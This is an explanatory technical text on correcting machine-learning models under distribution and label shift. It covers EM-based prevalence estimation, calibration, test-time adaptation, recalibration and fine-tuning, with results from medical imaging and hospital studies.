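Temperature scaling reduces a network's overall overconfidence, but it can leave the average probability of a class above or below that class's true share. Alexandari and colleagues therefore also add a separate constant to each class's score, a method they call bias-corrected temperature scaling. They recommend setting the source proportions in EM to the average calibrated probabilities on held-out source cases. If nothing has changed, EM then returns the source proportions.

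They tested the methods on images resampled to change the class mix. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights, using the largest samples in each experiment:

| Images and shift | EM, uncalibrated | Black-box | Regularised black-box | EM, bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extreme shift | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-100, extreme shift | 1.72 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
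| Retinas, healthy share up from 73% to 90% | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| Retinas, healthy share down from 73% to 50% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

EM was the worst method in three of the four rows without calibration, but the best in all four with bias correction. On the retinal images, rescaling with the bias-corrected estimates raised accuracy by 3.7 points when 90% of the patients were healthy and by 4.6 points when half were, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 points without calibration. Because the team created each shift by resampling, the label shift assumption held exactly, which is not guaranteed in a real hospital.

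Some models have no training data for the task, and so no source proportions. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to whatever options the user supplies. They replaced the missing proportions with Jev's average predictions on unlabelled source cases. Under simulated shifts, EM reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two tasks on which Jev was worst calibrated. It made no significant difference on the other three. Recalibrating Jev with labelled source cases reduced the gap much further, so a team that has such labels should recalibrate first.

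### Small samples

When samples are small, the estimated weights can be far from the truth, and the correction may do more harm than the shift. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, by Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), reduces this risk by pulling the weights towards 1, which means no correction. As *RLSbench* (2023) writes it, the method minimises

‖C · w − μ‖ + λ · ‖w − 1‖

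where C is the source confusion matrix and μ contains the target's predicted class shares. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the black-box equations, and λ sets the strength of the pull. In Alexandari and colleagues' tests on retinal images with 90% healthy patients, regularisation reduced the squared error of the predicted-class version from 0.32 to 0.05 with 500 cases, and from 0.049 to 0.025 with 1,500.

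A Bayesian version of EM has a similar effect. It adds imaginary cases to each class before computing the new proportions in step 3. If the rescaled probabilities of 200 patients add up to 20 ill people, and we add ten imaginary cases to each class, the next estimate of the proportion who are ill is 30/220, or 14%, instead of 10%. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) presents a method that estimates the number of imaginary cases from the data instead of fixing it. On two large image collections, its estimated proportions were up to 40% closer to the truth than those of earlier methods, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A version that updates after every new case was up to 12% closer.

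Another option is to report a range for each weight. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) compute a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted class share. They then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest values of each weight that fit all the intervals at once. These ranges are valid for any sample size if label shift holds, and they are never wider than those from an earlier method that solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers.

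Li and colleagues used the ranges of weights to build prediction sets that should contain the true label 90% of the time. Sets built from a single estimate of each weight, using 100 cases per site, contained it noticeably less often. On a news-classification task, sets built from single estimates also fell short of 90% under extreme shifts, while sets that allowed for the whole range of weights stayed above 90% but were larger.

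### LEIP: counting the confident cases first

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, by Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), introduces LEIP, which estimates class proportions in a few passes over the target cases instead of repeating until the estimate settles. It first counts the predicted classes among the cases with the most confident predictions. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, rescales each one's probabilities using the count so far, and adds its most probable class to the count. Finally, it rescales every case's probabilities using the resulting proportions and counts again.

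Zhang and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using bias-corrected calibration for all but simple counting. The figures are average squared errors of the weights, in thousandths:

| Method | Extreme shift, 2,500 held-out source cases | Mild shift, 2,500 | Mild shift, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 50.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Regularised black-box | 4.7 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
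| EM | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| LEIP | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

LEIP had a smaller error than EM and the regularised method in every column, but simple counting was better than all three for the mild shift with 1,000 held-out source cases. This was probably due in part to the calibration, which had to fit a constant for each class from those 1,000 cases. LEIP's error fell to 0.3 with plain temperature scaling and source proportions counted from the labels. A team with few source labels should therefore prefer a simple calibration. Lipton and colleagues advise correcting only when a test has detected a shift.

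LEIP assigns each case entirely to one class, so it relies on an accurate classifier. On the diagnostic test, it would estimate a prevalence of 27% or 0%, depending on how it handled ties in confidence, while EM and black-box estimation both give 10%.

More accurate proportions did not always make predictions more useful either. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the classifier's probabilities under extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly, but the share of each class that the model correctly identified, averaged across classes, dropped significantly. As in the diagnostic example, the rescaled model missed more cases of the rare classes. Under milder shifts, rescaling made no significant difference to accuracy.

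### When the classes themselves look different

All these methods assume that the distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged. Suppose the diagnostic test gives a false positive for 25% of healthy people instead of 20%, perhaps because the target laboratory uses different equipment. If the true prevalence is 10%, then 31.5% of people test positive, and the estimated prevalence is (0.315 − 0.2)/0.7, or 16%. The corrected probability of illness after a positive result is 47%, but the true figure is 29%. More unlabelled cases would narrow the interval around the estimate without removing this error.

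A small share of unusual cases causes less error. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) proves that when some target cases belong to none of the known classes, the error they add to the maximum likelihood estimate depends on how common they are, not on what they look like. If 2% of the target samples in the diagnostic example were contaminated and all of those tested positive, the estimated prevalence would rise only from 10% to 12%.

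Analysts can partly check the assumption by weighting the source cases by the estimated class weights and comparing their inputs with the target inputs. Lipton and colleagues suggest this check, using a distance like the one in the MMD test. If the difference is much larger than sampling error, class proportions alone do not explain the shift. The comparison has to use more than the predicted classes, because in the diagnostic example the weighted source has exactly as many predicted positives as the target whether or not the false-positive rate has changed.

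Li and colleagues tested their method on a real change of location, with driving images from Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Even with the true class weights, the prediction sets contained the correct label less than 90% of the time, so the label shift assumption probably did not hold. The sets based on ranges of weights stayed above 90%, but only because the ranges were wide enough to compensate for some of the violation. As samples grow, the ranges narrow and this protection shrinks.

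### A class missing from the target's labels

Two sites may also use different lists of classes. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a model on gene activity to sort breast tumours into six subtypes. They applied it to two groups of patients whose labels followed PAM50, a standard with only five. The sixth subtype, claudin-low, does not exist in that standard, so every claudin-low prediction counted as an error. The table shows the accuracy with and without removing that class from the model's options:

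| Correction | TCGA-BRCA (987 patients) | GSE21653 (266 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.76% | 63.16% |
| EM with all six classes | 75.99% | 68.42% |
| Claudin-low removed | 79.74% | 68.42% |
| Claudin-low removed, then EM | 80.65% | 74.06% |

With all six classes available, EM estimated that 7.5% of the TCGA-BRCA patients had claudin-low tumours, but the true share under the target's standard was zero. The estimate may reflect tumours that resembled the source's claudin-low cases. The model had assigned 22% of basal-like and 44% of normal-like tumours to that class, which suggests that similar tumours are labelled differently under the target's standard. If so, the inputs within those classes have changed, and the label shift assumption does not hold.

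Most of the improvement on TCGA-BRCA came from removing an answer that could never be correct, so it does not show that the model became better at distinguishing tumours. EM then raised accuracy by a further 0.9 points but reduced the average F1 across classes from 0.757 to 0.737, because it shifted predictions towards the most common subtype.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an analyst could detect the missing class from unlabelled predictions. One detector, which compared statistical models with different sets of classes, reported a missing class in 27 of 30 simulated groups in which no class was missing. The best of six other detectors, a simple rule based on EM's estimated proportions, identified exactly the right set of missing classes in 55% of 720 simulated groups. Its performance fell sharply when both the inputs and the class proportions had shifted.

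The most damaging mismatch in Liu and colleagues' simulations involved merging two classes. When the target site recorded luminal B tumours as luminal A, the uncorrected model's accuracy was still a reassuring 79%, but using the right list of classes would have raised it by 12 percentage points. They recommend taking the list from the target site's documentation before estimating proportions.

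## Updating the model with unlabelled data or a few labels

Reweighting needs source cases that resemble the target's, and rescaling for changed class proportions assumes that each class looks the same as before. A new scanner or tissue stain can break both conditions, but the team can still change the model itself. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using only the unlabelled cases it receives. These updates can restore accuracy to a model that has lost a lot of it, but they can also ruin a model that was working. Even a small labelled sample allows safer updates, provided the team changes few parameters.

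### Recomputing normalisation statistics

The batch normalisation layers in many image networks rescale each internal feature as follows:

normalised value = γ · (value − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are constants learned in training. A deployed network normally keeps the μ and σ of the source images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) recomputes them from unlabelled target images. Because a small batch gives noisy estimates, it blends the two sites' values:

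μ = (N · μ_source + n · μ_target) / (N + n)

where n is the number of target images in the batch and N sets how much the source value counts. The variance σ² gets the same treatment. This removes the shift entirely if the new equipment has changed only the mean and spread of each feature.

Suppose a network detects tumours from one feature, which averages 0 in normal tissue and 1 in tumours, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. Half the source images show tumours, so the feature's overall mean is 0.5. The network classifies anything above the mean as a tumour and misclassifies 0.6% of images. A new scanner then adds 2 to every value, and the network classifies every image as a tumour. Recomputing the mean on the new images moves the cutoff to 2.5 and brings the error back to 0.6%.

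Suppose the scanner is the same but only 10% of the target images show tumours. The mean falls to 0.1, and if the team recomputes it, so does the cutoff. The network then calls 31% of normal images tumours, and its error rises from 0.6% to 28%, although it needed no correction. The same thing can happen when a batch comes entirely from one healthy patient. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that real shifts often combine changed inputs with a changed class mix, so a team can't assume that only the inputs have changed.

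### Aligning source and target features

Feature alignment changes the network until a domain classifier can no longer distinguish source features from target features. One common version alternates between training the classifier and updating the network to make the classifier less accurate, while keeping the network accurate on labelled source cases.

If alignment succeeds completely, the network predicts each class equally often at both sites. Let s be the true share of tumours at the source and t the true share at the target. The predicted share can differ from s by at most the source error, and from t by at most the target error, so

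source error + target error ≥ | s − t |

If tumours appear in 50% of source images but only 10% of target images, a network that perfectly aligns the source and target feature distributions and has a 1% source error must misclassify at least 39% of target images.

Equal class shares do not guarantee a good alignment. It could match the target's tumours with the source's normal tissue, and the domain classifier would be just as unable to tell the sites apart.

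### Minimising entropy

*Tent* (2020) introduced a method that needs no source data at the target site. It makes the model's predictions more confident by reducing their entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over the classes. With two classes, H is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1. For each batch of target images, the method computes the average entropy and takes a gradient step to lower it. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains, it changes only the constants γ and β in the normalisation layers. The assumption is that confident predictions are mostly right and that uncertain cases belong to the class they already lean towards.

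A model with one adjustable constant shows how this can go wrong. Let z be the log-odds of a tumour, log(p/(1 − p)), and add the same constant b to every case's z. A gradient step then changes b in proportion to the

average of z · p(1 − p)

Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance of a tumour for 85% of images and an 80% chance for the other 15%. Each image in the first group pushes b down as much as each image in the second pushes it up, but the first group is larger, so b falls. This lowers the predicted chance of a tumour for every image, and the next step pushes b down again. Eventually the model classifies every image as normal, whatever the true share of tumours.

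Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a network on lymph-node images from one hospital, adapted it to other hospitals, and counted its predictions. They also adapted a network for everyday photographs to images with heavy artificial fog.

| Target and predicted class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
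|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4, tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5, tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Foggy photographs, geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The update helped at hospital 4, where the predictions were moderately skewed. At hospital 5, the shift had already caused the model to classify more than half of the tumour images as normal, and after the update it classified all of them as normal. Some later methods skip uncertain cases, but that does not help if the wrong predictions are confident.

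Nielen and colleagues' own method divides each case's entropy by the share of predictions in its class. In the example above, this gives the two groups equal total influence, so b stays where it is. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of each class that the model gets right, on images they had kept out of the update:

| Images | No update | Tent | Weighted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
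| Lymph nodes, five hospitals | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Tumours of four organs | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Mammograms | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

Tent's average gain on lymph nodes was small, but its accuracy changed much more on some hospital pairs. On a substantial fraction of pairs, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. This did not happen with the weighted version.

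The weighting suits the lymph-node images because half of them show tumours. In a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, the few positive predictions would together count as much as all the negative ones, even if most of the positives were wrong. The method also did worse when photographs arrived sorted by class, with an accuracy of 38.2% at the default setting, compared with 48.8% in random order.

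Entropy minimisation also makes confidence harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that Tent's calibration error rose steadily with the severity of the shift. A model that has collapsed can be nearly 100% confident but right only half the time. Average confidence is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether the update worked.

### Training on the model's own predictions

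In self-training, the team runs the model on the target cases, keeps the predictions above a confidence threshold such as 90%, and retrains the model on those cases as if the predictions were labels. The team can then repeat the process with the retrained model. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes self-training as a widely used alternative to entropy minimisation.

Suppose a crop model makes 700 confident predictions, 70 of them wrong, and is retrained on all 700. If the errors are scattered across crops and conditions, the 630 correct labels may outweigh them. But if all 70 are sorghum fields misclassified as maize, retraining reinforces that mistake, and the next round produces more errors of the same kind with higher confidence. A stricter confidence threshold doesn't remove these errors, because the model is already confident in them.

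None of the four approaches can correct a pure concept shift, and after the change in sepsis criteria, self-training would reinforce the old definition.

### How often updates without labels help

In *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared twenty methods on seven types of medical image. Their benchmark, MedSeg-TTA, consists of segmentation tasks, such as outlining the liver on a CT scan. They scored the outlines by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. The table gives Dice scores out of 100, calculated from the results for individual methods.

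| Task | Source images | Target, no update | Average of 20 methods | Tent | Best method | Methods that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | 70.6 | 59.4 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 2 |
| Liver, CT | 89.5 | 66.0 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 0 |
| Retina | 95.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 4 |
| Thyroid, ultrasound | 72.2 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 1 |
| Bowel tissue, pathology | 83.6 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 87.1 | 14 |
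| Skin lesions | 92.8 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 11 |
| Lungs, chest X-ray | 95.6 | 90.9 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 96.6 | 2 |

In 34 of the 140 combinations, the model did worse after the update. Updates helped most where the shift had lowered the model's score the most. On CT and ultrasound, where the score had dropped by about 24 points, the update improved it in 39 of 40 combinations. On pathology, where the score had dropped by only 3 points, most methods lowered it further. A team that has little reason to think its model is failing should probably not update it.

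The column of best scores overstates what a team could achieve, because choosing the best method requires labels. One method, SmaRT, came second on five of the seven tasks and last on pathology, where it lowered the score from 80.3 to 73.9. Yu and colleagues also note that results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which a site without labels has no reliable way to choose. The most consistent method, SFDA-FSM, had the best score on five tasks. It replaces the low-frequency content of the target images so that their broad appearance resembles that of the source images.

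Some of the largest gains may have causes other than correcting the shift. For example, the best ultrasound score is 11 points higher than the original model's score on source images, perhaps because the target images are easier or because the extra training improved a weak model.

An update can also improve one measure and worsen another. On CT, Tent raised the Dice score by 3 points, but the 95th-percentile distance between the predicted and true outlines grew from 13.9 to 23.1. The updated model might therefore be less useful to a surgeon who needs to know where the liver ends.

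Results for classifying pathology images were less encouraging. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen adaptation methods with an unadapted baseline on lymph-node images from five hospitals and on bowel tissue. Across 2,958 runs with five networks, no method raised the average AUC by more than 0.001. Recomputing normalisation statistics lowered it by 0.016, a method called ROID by 0.039, and T3A, which builds a template for each class from the model's confident predictions, by 0.134.

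In Nielen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, ROID raised balanced accuracy on lymph-node images from 87.4% to 94.8%. The choice of measure may account for part of the difference, because an update that moves a badly placed cutoff can raise balanced accuracy a lot without changing the AUC. But this does not explain why ROID lowered the AUC. The networks also differed. In three of the five networks in Bahumanya and colleagues' study, only the last few layers could be updated, which limited both gains and losses.

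Bahumanya and colleagues counted 54 runs in which the AUC hardly changed but the calibration error rose by more than 5 percentage points. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, would not have revealed most of these failures, because in 51 of the runs the method did not change the network's features and the heat maps stayed the same.

A team should keep a copy of the original model and compare the predicted class shares before and after an update. A shift towards a single class is a good reason to restore the original. This comparison cannot confirm that the update helped, but for a model with two classes, the team can check by labelling a few cases. Whenever the old and new models disagree, exactly one is right, so the team only needs labels for a random sample of the disagreements. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of cases, and the team labels 50 of these.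 If the new model is right in 35 (70%) and the old one in 15 (30%), accuracy has risen by about 0.10 × (70% − 30%) = 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

### How many parameters to change

A team with labels from the target site can fit the model to them, whatever kind of shift has occurred, but has to decide how much of the model to change. The table gives typical numbers for a network that predicts one disease from 1,024 features.

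| What the team changes | Parameters | What this can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1 | Probabilities that are too high or too low overall |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | Overconfidence or underconfidence as well |
| Last layer | 1,025 | How much each feature counts, and so the ranking of patients |
| Small adapter in one layer | 8,192 | The features themselves, within limits |
| All weights | Millions | Almost anything, with enough labels |

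Changing too few parameters leaves a bias that more labels will not remove. Changing too many causes overfitting, in which the model learns accidents of the labelled sample. For small models and fairly large samples, a standard approximation shows the cost. Log loss is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Fitting k parameters to n random labels raises the expected log loss on new cases by about

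k / (2n)

above what the best possible values would give. An extra parameter is worth fitting if it can reduce the loss by more than this.

Suppose a model gives every patient a 35% chance of illness, but only 20% are ill. The right intercept would reduce the log loss by 0.054, so fitting the intercept lowers the loss on average once there are about ten labels. If 30% are ill, the possible reduction is only 0.0056, and fitting needs about 90 labels before it does so.

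### Recalibrating with one or two parameters

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its probabilities:

corrected log-odds = α + β · original log-odds

For an intercept-only update, the team fixes the slope β at 1 and chooses α so that the average corrected probability equals the share of ill patients in the labelled sample. With two classes, this has the same form as rescaling for changed class proportions, but the team uses the labels to set the size of the correction.

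The result is still rough with few labels. If about 20% of patients are ill and the model's probabilities do not vary much, 50 labels determine the odds only to within a factor of 2 either way. When the corrected probability is 20%, the true probability could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, or from 15% to 26% with 200 labels.

Fitting the slope as well as the intercept corrects overconfidence, as temperature scaling does. A slope of 0.5 with an intercept of 0 changes a prediction of 95% to 81% and one of 5% to 19%. A positive slope leaves the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged.

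A slope is hard to estimate if the model gives most patients similar scores. When the true slope is close to 1, its standard error is roughly

1 / ( s · √( n · p(1 − p) ) )

where s is the standard deviation of the original log-odds and p is the share of patients with the outcome. If s is 0.5 and p is 15%, the 95% margin is 0.37 with 905 patients, 0.19 with 3,187 and 0.09 with 15,299.

These are the sample sizes in a study of three hospitals in Tennessee. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, examined the LACE+ index, which predicts whether a patient will die or return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. They fitted the intercept and slope on one year's patients and tested them on a later year's. A published guideline on sample size set the number of patients needed:

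| Hospital | Patients needed | Patients available | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban medical centre | 14,244 | 42,303 | 0.63 |
| First rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 | 0.68 |
| Second rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 | 0.56 |

The urban centre's correction worked less well at the rural hospitals. Corrections fitted to each rural hospital's own patients brought calibration closer to the ideal, but the results varied more from year to year. Pooling all three hospitals' data made little difference, because the urban centre supplied 88% to 97% of the patients. Falling short of the guideline figures, which are a standard for precise recalibration, therefore doesn't make a local correction useless. At the second rural hospital, however, the score would hardly distinguish patients who return from those who do not, even if it were perfectly calibrated.

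Brown and colleagues also simulated hospital networks with intensive-care data from across the US. They measured how far the intercept and slope of the corrected predictions were from the ideal values of 0 and 1, so smaller distances are better:

| Hospital group | Main site's correction | Pooled correction | Local correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, first | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Northeast, second | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
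| Northeast, third | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| South, first | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| South, second | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| South, third | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Local correction was the best of the three in five groups, including all the northeastern ones, none of which had enough patients by the guideline. It was by far the worst in the last group, even though that group had 3,242 patients, more than any northeastern group. The main site's correction already worked well there, so a local one could add little. Its poor result could be due to sampling error or to a change in the patients between the fitting year and the test year. A compromise is to start from the main site's intercept and slope and penalize departures from them, with the penalty mattering less as local labels accumulate.

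The team also tried to enlarge the small samples. Repeating local patients at random adds no information, and in the simulation it left calibration almost unchanged. Adding artificial patients from generative models helped at some sites but did great harm at others, with distances as high as 2.4 in the northeastern groups.

Recalibration is not enough when a model no longer ranks patients correctly. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (Gou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a score developed for people with diabetes to adults in general. Its AUC was about 0.41, worse than chance. Further training raised the AUC to 0.67, but that took about 12,500 labelled patients, of whom only around 525 had been admitted to hospital.

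### Changing the last layer or the whole network

Retraining only the last layer is a good choice if the features still separate the classes at the target site. But 1,025 parameters are already too many for 100 labels without some restraint, since a linear layer with that many inputs can nearly always fit 100 labels perfectly, even random ones. A penalty on the distance from the original weights prevents this:

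loss on target labels + λ · ‖w − w_source‖²

A large λ keeps the model close to the original, and a small one lets the labels determine the weights.

If a new stain makes tumours and normal tissue look alike in the features, as partly happened at hospital 5, no last layer can fully separate them, and the team has to change the features. An adapter does this with few parameters. Instead of changing a 1,024 × 1,024 table of weights W, which has about a million entries, the team adds the product of two narrow tables:

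W + A · B

where A has 1,024 rows and 4 columns and B has 4 rows and 1,024 columns. Only their 8,192 entries change in training. If B starts at zero, the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

Fine-tuning all the weights is the most flexible option. Yang, Carlon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units*, measured how many labels it takes. People with Parkinson's disease sometimes freeze while walking, and experts measure freezing by marking each episode on video frame by frame. The team trained a network to find these episodes in motion-sensor data from 85 people in Leuven, then tested it on 256 people in six other cohorts. Their main measure was agreement with the experts on the percentage of time each person spent frozen, where 1 is perfect agreement.

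Agreement was 0.886 in Leuven but averaged 0.562 elsewhere. The team then fine-tuned the network on 10 to 360 minutes of labelled recordings from each cohort, as far as the data allowed, and trained new networks from scratch on the same recordings. With fine-tuning, agreement levelled off at 0.732 with about 50 minutes of recordings. Networks trained from scratch reached 0.645 with 50 minutes and levelled off at 0.708 with 90. For the number of episodes, fine-tuning levelled off at 0.623, also with about 50 minutes, while training from scratch needed 270 minutes of recordings to reach 0.528.

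The averages favour fine-tuning, but the results after 50 minutes differ greatly between cohorts:

| Cohort | No update | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.616 | 0.847 | 0.932 |
| Twente | 0.610 | 0.838 | 0.961 |
| Federal University of ABC | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.676 |
| Radboud | 0.481 | 0.761 | 0.444 |
| Xuanwu | 0.824 | 0.845 | 0.522 |
| Mobilise-D | 0.426 | 0.478 | 0.337 |

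Training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning in three of the six cohorts. The Twente and ABC cohorts used one sensor instead of five, and the team filled the missing inputs with zeros. The Stanford experts appear to have counted long periods of shuffling as freezing, which the Leuven experts had not. In these cohorts, what the old network had learned may have partly hindered it. But Xuanwu had only two sensors, and fine-tuning worked much better there, so such differences don't reliably predict which method will work better.

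In the Radboud cohort, patients stopped on purpose during the task, and the network misclassified these stops as freezing. Simulating an expert who deleted every false alarm from recordings without freezing raised agreement to 0.893, compared with 0.761 from fine-tuning. Knowing why a model fails can therefore improve its results more than fine-tuning it on an hour of labelled data.

Fifty minutes is also the length of the recordings, and the experts' work on them takes longer. Depending on the cohort, the recordings could come from five people or fifty. A clinic with 50 minutes from only a few patients may benefit less than one with a minute from each of 50.

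### Keeping tuning and testing apart

A model's performance on the labels used to tune it overestimates its performance on new cases. In the approximation above, fitting k parameters makes the log loss about k/(2n) lower on the tuning labels, and about k/(2n) higher on new cases, than the expected loss of the best possible parameter values. The two losses therefore differ by about k/n.

Choosing between versions of a model also inflates the measured accuracy, even if the team fits nothing to the labels. Suppose it tests twenty updated models on the same 100 labels, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 87% by chance. Similar models make similar errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the best score would still be a biased estimate of that model's accuracy.

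The simplest solution is to set some labels aside at random for testing before any tuning, but with 100 labels, that leaves few for either purpose. Cross-validation uses them more efficiently. The team divides the labels into, for example, five groups, tunes the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on every group. Every label contributes to the estimate, and each tuned model is tested only on labels that weren't used to tune it. All the cases from one patient or field have to stay in the same group, as in Yang and colleagues' study, where no participant appeared in both the tuning data and the test data.

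If the team also uses cross-validation to choose between methods such as recalibration and full fine-tuning, it has to make that choice separately within each set of tuning groups. Otherwise the test groups influence the choice, and the estimate is too high again.

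## Evidence from hospitals

When a model moves to another hospital, the equipment, patients, disease prevalence and doctors' labelling habits can all change at once. Most of the experiments described so far altered one or two of these artificially. Studies of real hospital data are a harder test, but they rarely show which change worsened the model's performance.

### How much accuracy a model loses

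In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained five image networks on American mammograms to find cancer, then tested four of them on mammograms from three other countries. They left out the fifth because it never learned the task well. For each collection, the table gives the AUC of ResNet-50, a standard network first trained on everyday photographs, and of the network that did best.

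| Collection | Images | Show cancer | ResNet-50 | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (source), digitised film | 714 | 40% | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| China, digital | 1,032 | 70% | 0.568 | 0.612 |
| India, mixed digital | 509 | 23% | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| UK, digitised film | 322 | 16% | 0.630 | 0.681 |

The four remaining networks lost between 0.165 and 0.320 at every target. Sensitivity fell just as seriously. At a threshold that flags 5% of healthy images, ResNet-50 detected 47% of cancers at the source but only 11% to 14% at the targets. Flagging 5% of images at random would detect 5% of cancers. A hospital without labels could not determine that threshold for its own images, so its false-positive rate might also differ from the intended 5%.

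Different cancer rates alone cannot explain these losses, because pure label shift leaves AUC and sensitivity at a fixed specificity unchanged. Either the images of cancers and healthy breasts differed between collections, or the labels meant different things. The Chinese labels came from biopsies, while other collections relied partly on radiologists' assessments. Gabbualoy and colleagues acknowledge that their study design cannot separate these causes. They suggest using the expectation-maximisation (EM) correction for class proportions to restore sensitivity at 95% specificity, but this cannot work because, with two classes, the correction leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

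Losses are usually smaller than this. The same paper cites a review of 89 radiology studies in which the median fall in AUC at new sites was about 0.03. It also cites a New York mammography model whose AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76 in Australia. The four-country networks were trained on a single public collection of film images and processed each image separately, without combining the views from an examination. Training on film does not fully explain their losses, since ResNet-50 also lost 0.24 on the British film images.

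ResNet-50 was the best network on the American source images, slightly ahead of Mammo-CLIP, which had first learned from mammograms and their written reports. Mammo-CLIP was significantly better on the Chinese and Indian images, so a hospital in China or India that chose by source accuracy would have picked the worse network for its patients. This result is also a reason for caution about the agreement-on-the-line method, which relies on networks' accuracies at two sites following a single line.

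The networks' probabilities were also poorly calibrated at the target sites. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 5.5 percentage points for ResNet-50 at the source, but it reached 40 points for Mammo-CLIP in China and 45 for another network in the UK. Gabbualoy and colleagues fitted a temperature on the source images and applied it to every target, which reduced the error by only 1 to 5 points. Temperature scaling does not change the AUC, and it pulls every probability towards 50%. Probabilities need to rise when the cancer rate goes from 40% to 70%, and fall when it goes to 16%. An intercept fitted to local labels could shift them in the right direction, but the team did not test one.

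### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied the whole process, from detecting a shift to updating the model, on one set of records from 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The records come from GEMINI, the dataset on which Nguyen and colleagues tested their D3M monitor. Every 24 hours, a neural network uses 91 features, including laboratory results and transfusions, to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

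The shift detector runs a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the network's outputs. The team chose this combination because it worked best on artificial shifts, then tried it on real differences between groups, hospitals and periods:

| Change | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more strongly the younger they were |
| Men or women only | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
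| Community hospitals to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Academic hospitals to community hospitals | No |
| Number of BNP or D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| COVID-19, all data together | No |
| COVID-19, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The one-way result for hospital type is possible even though MMD gives the same distance in both directions, because the network is trained on patients at community hospitals in one case and academic hospitals in the other. Its outputs therefore need not change by the same amount. The COVID-19 result depends on the length of the window, since a few unusual weeks make up a small share of several months of data.

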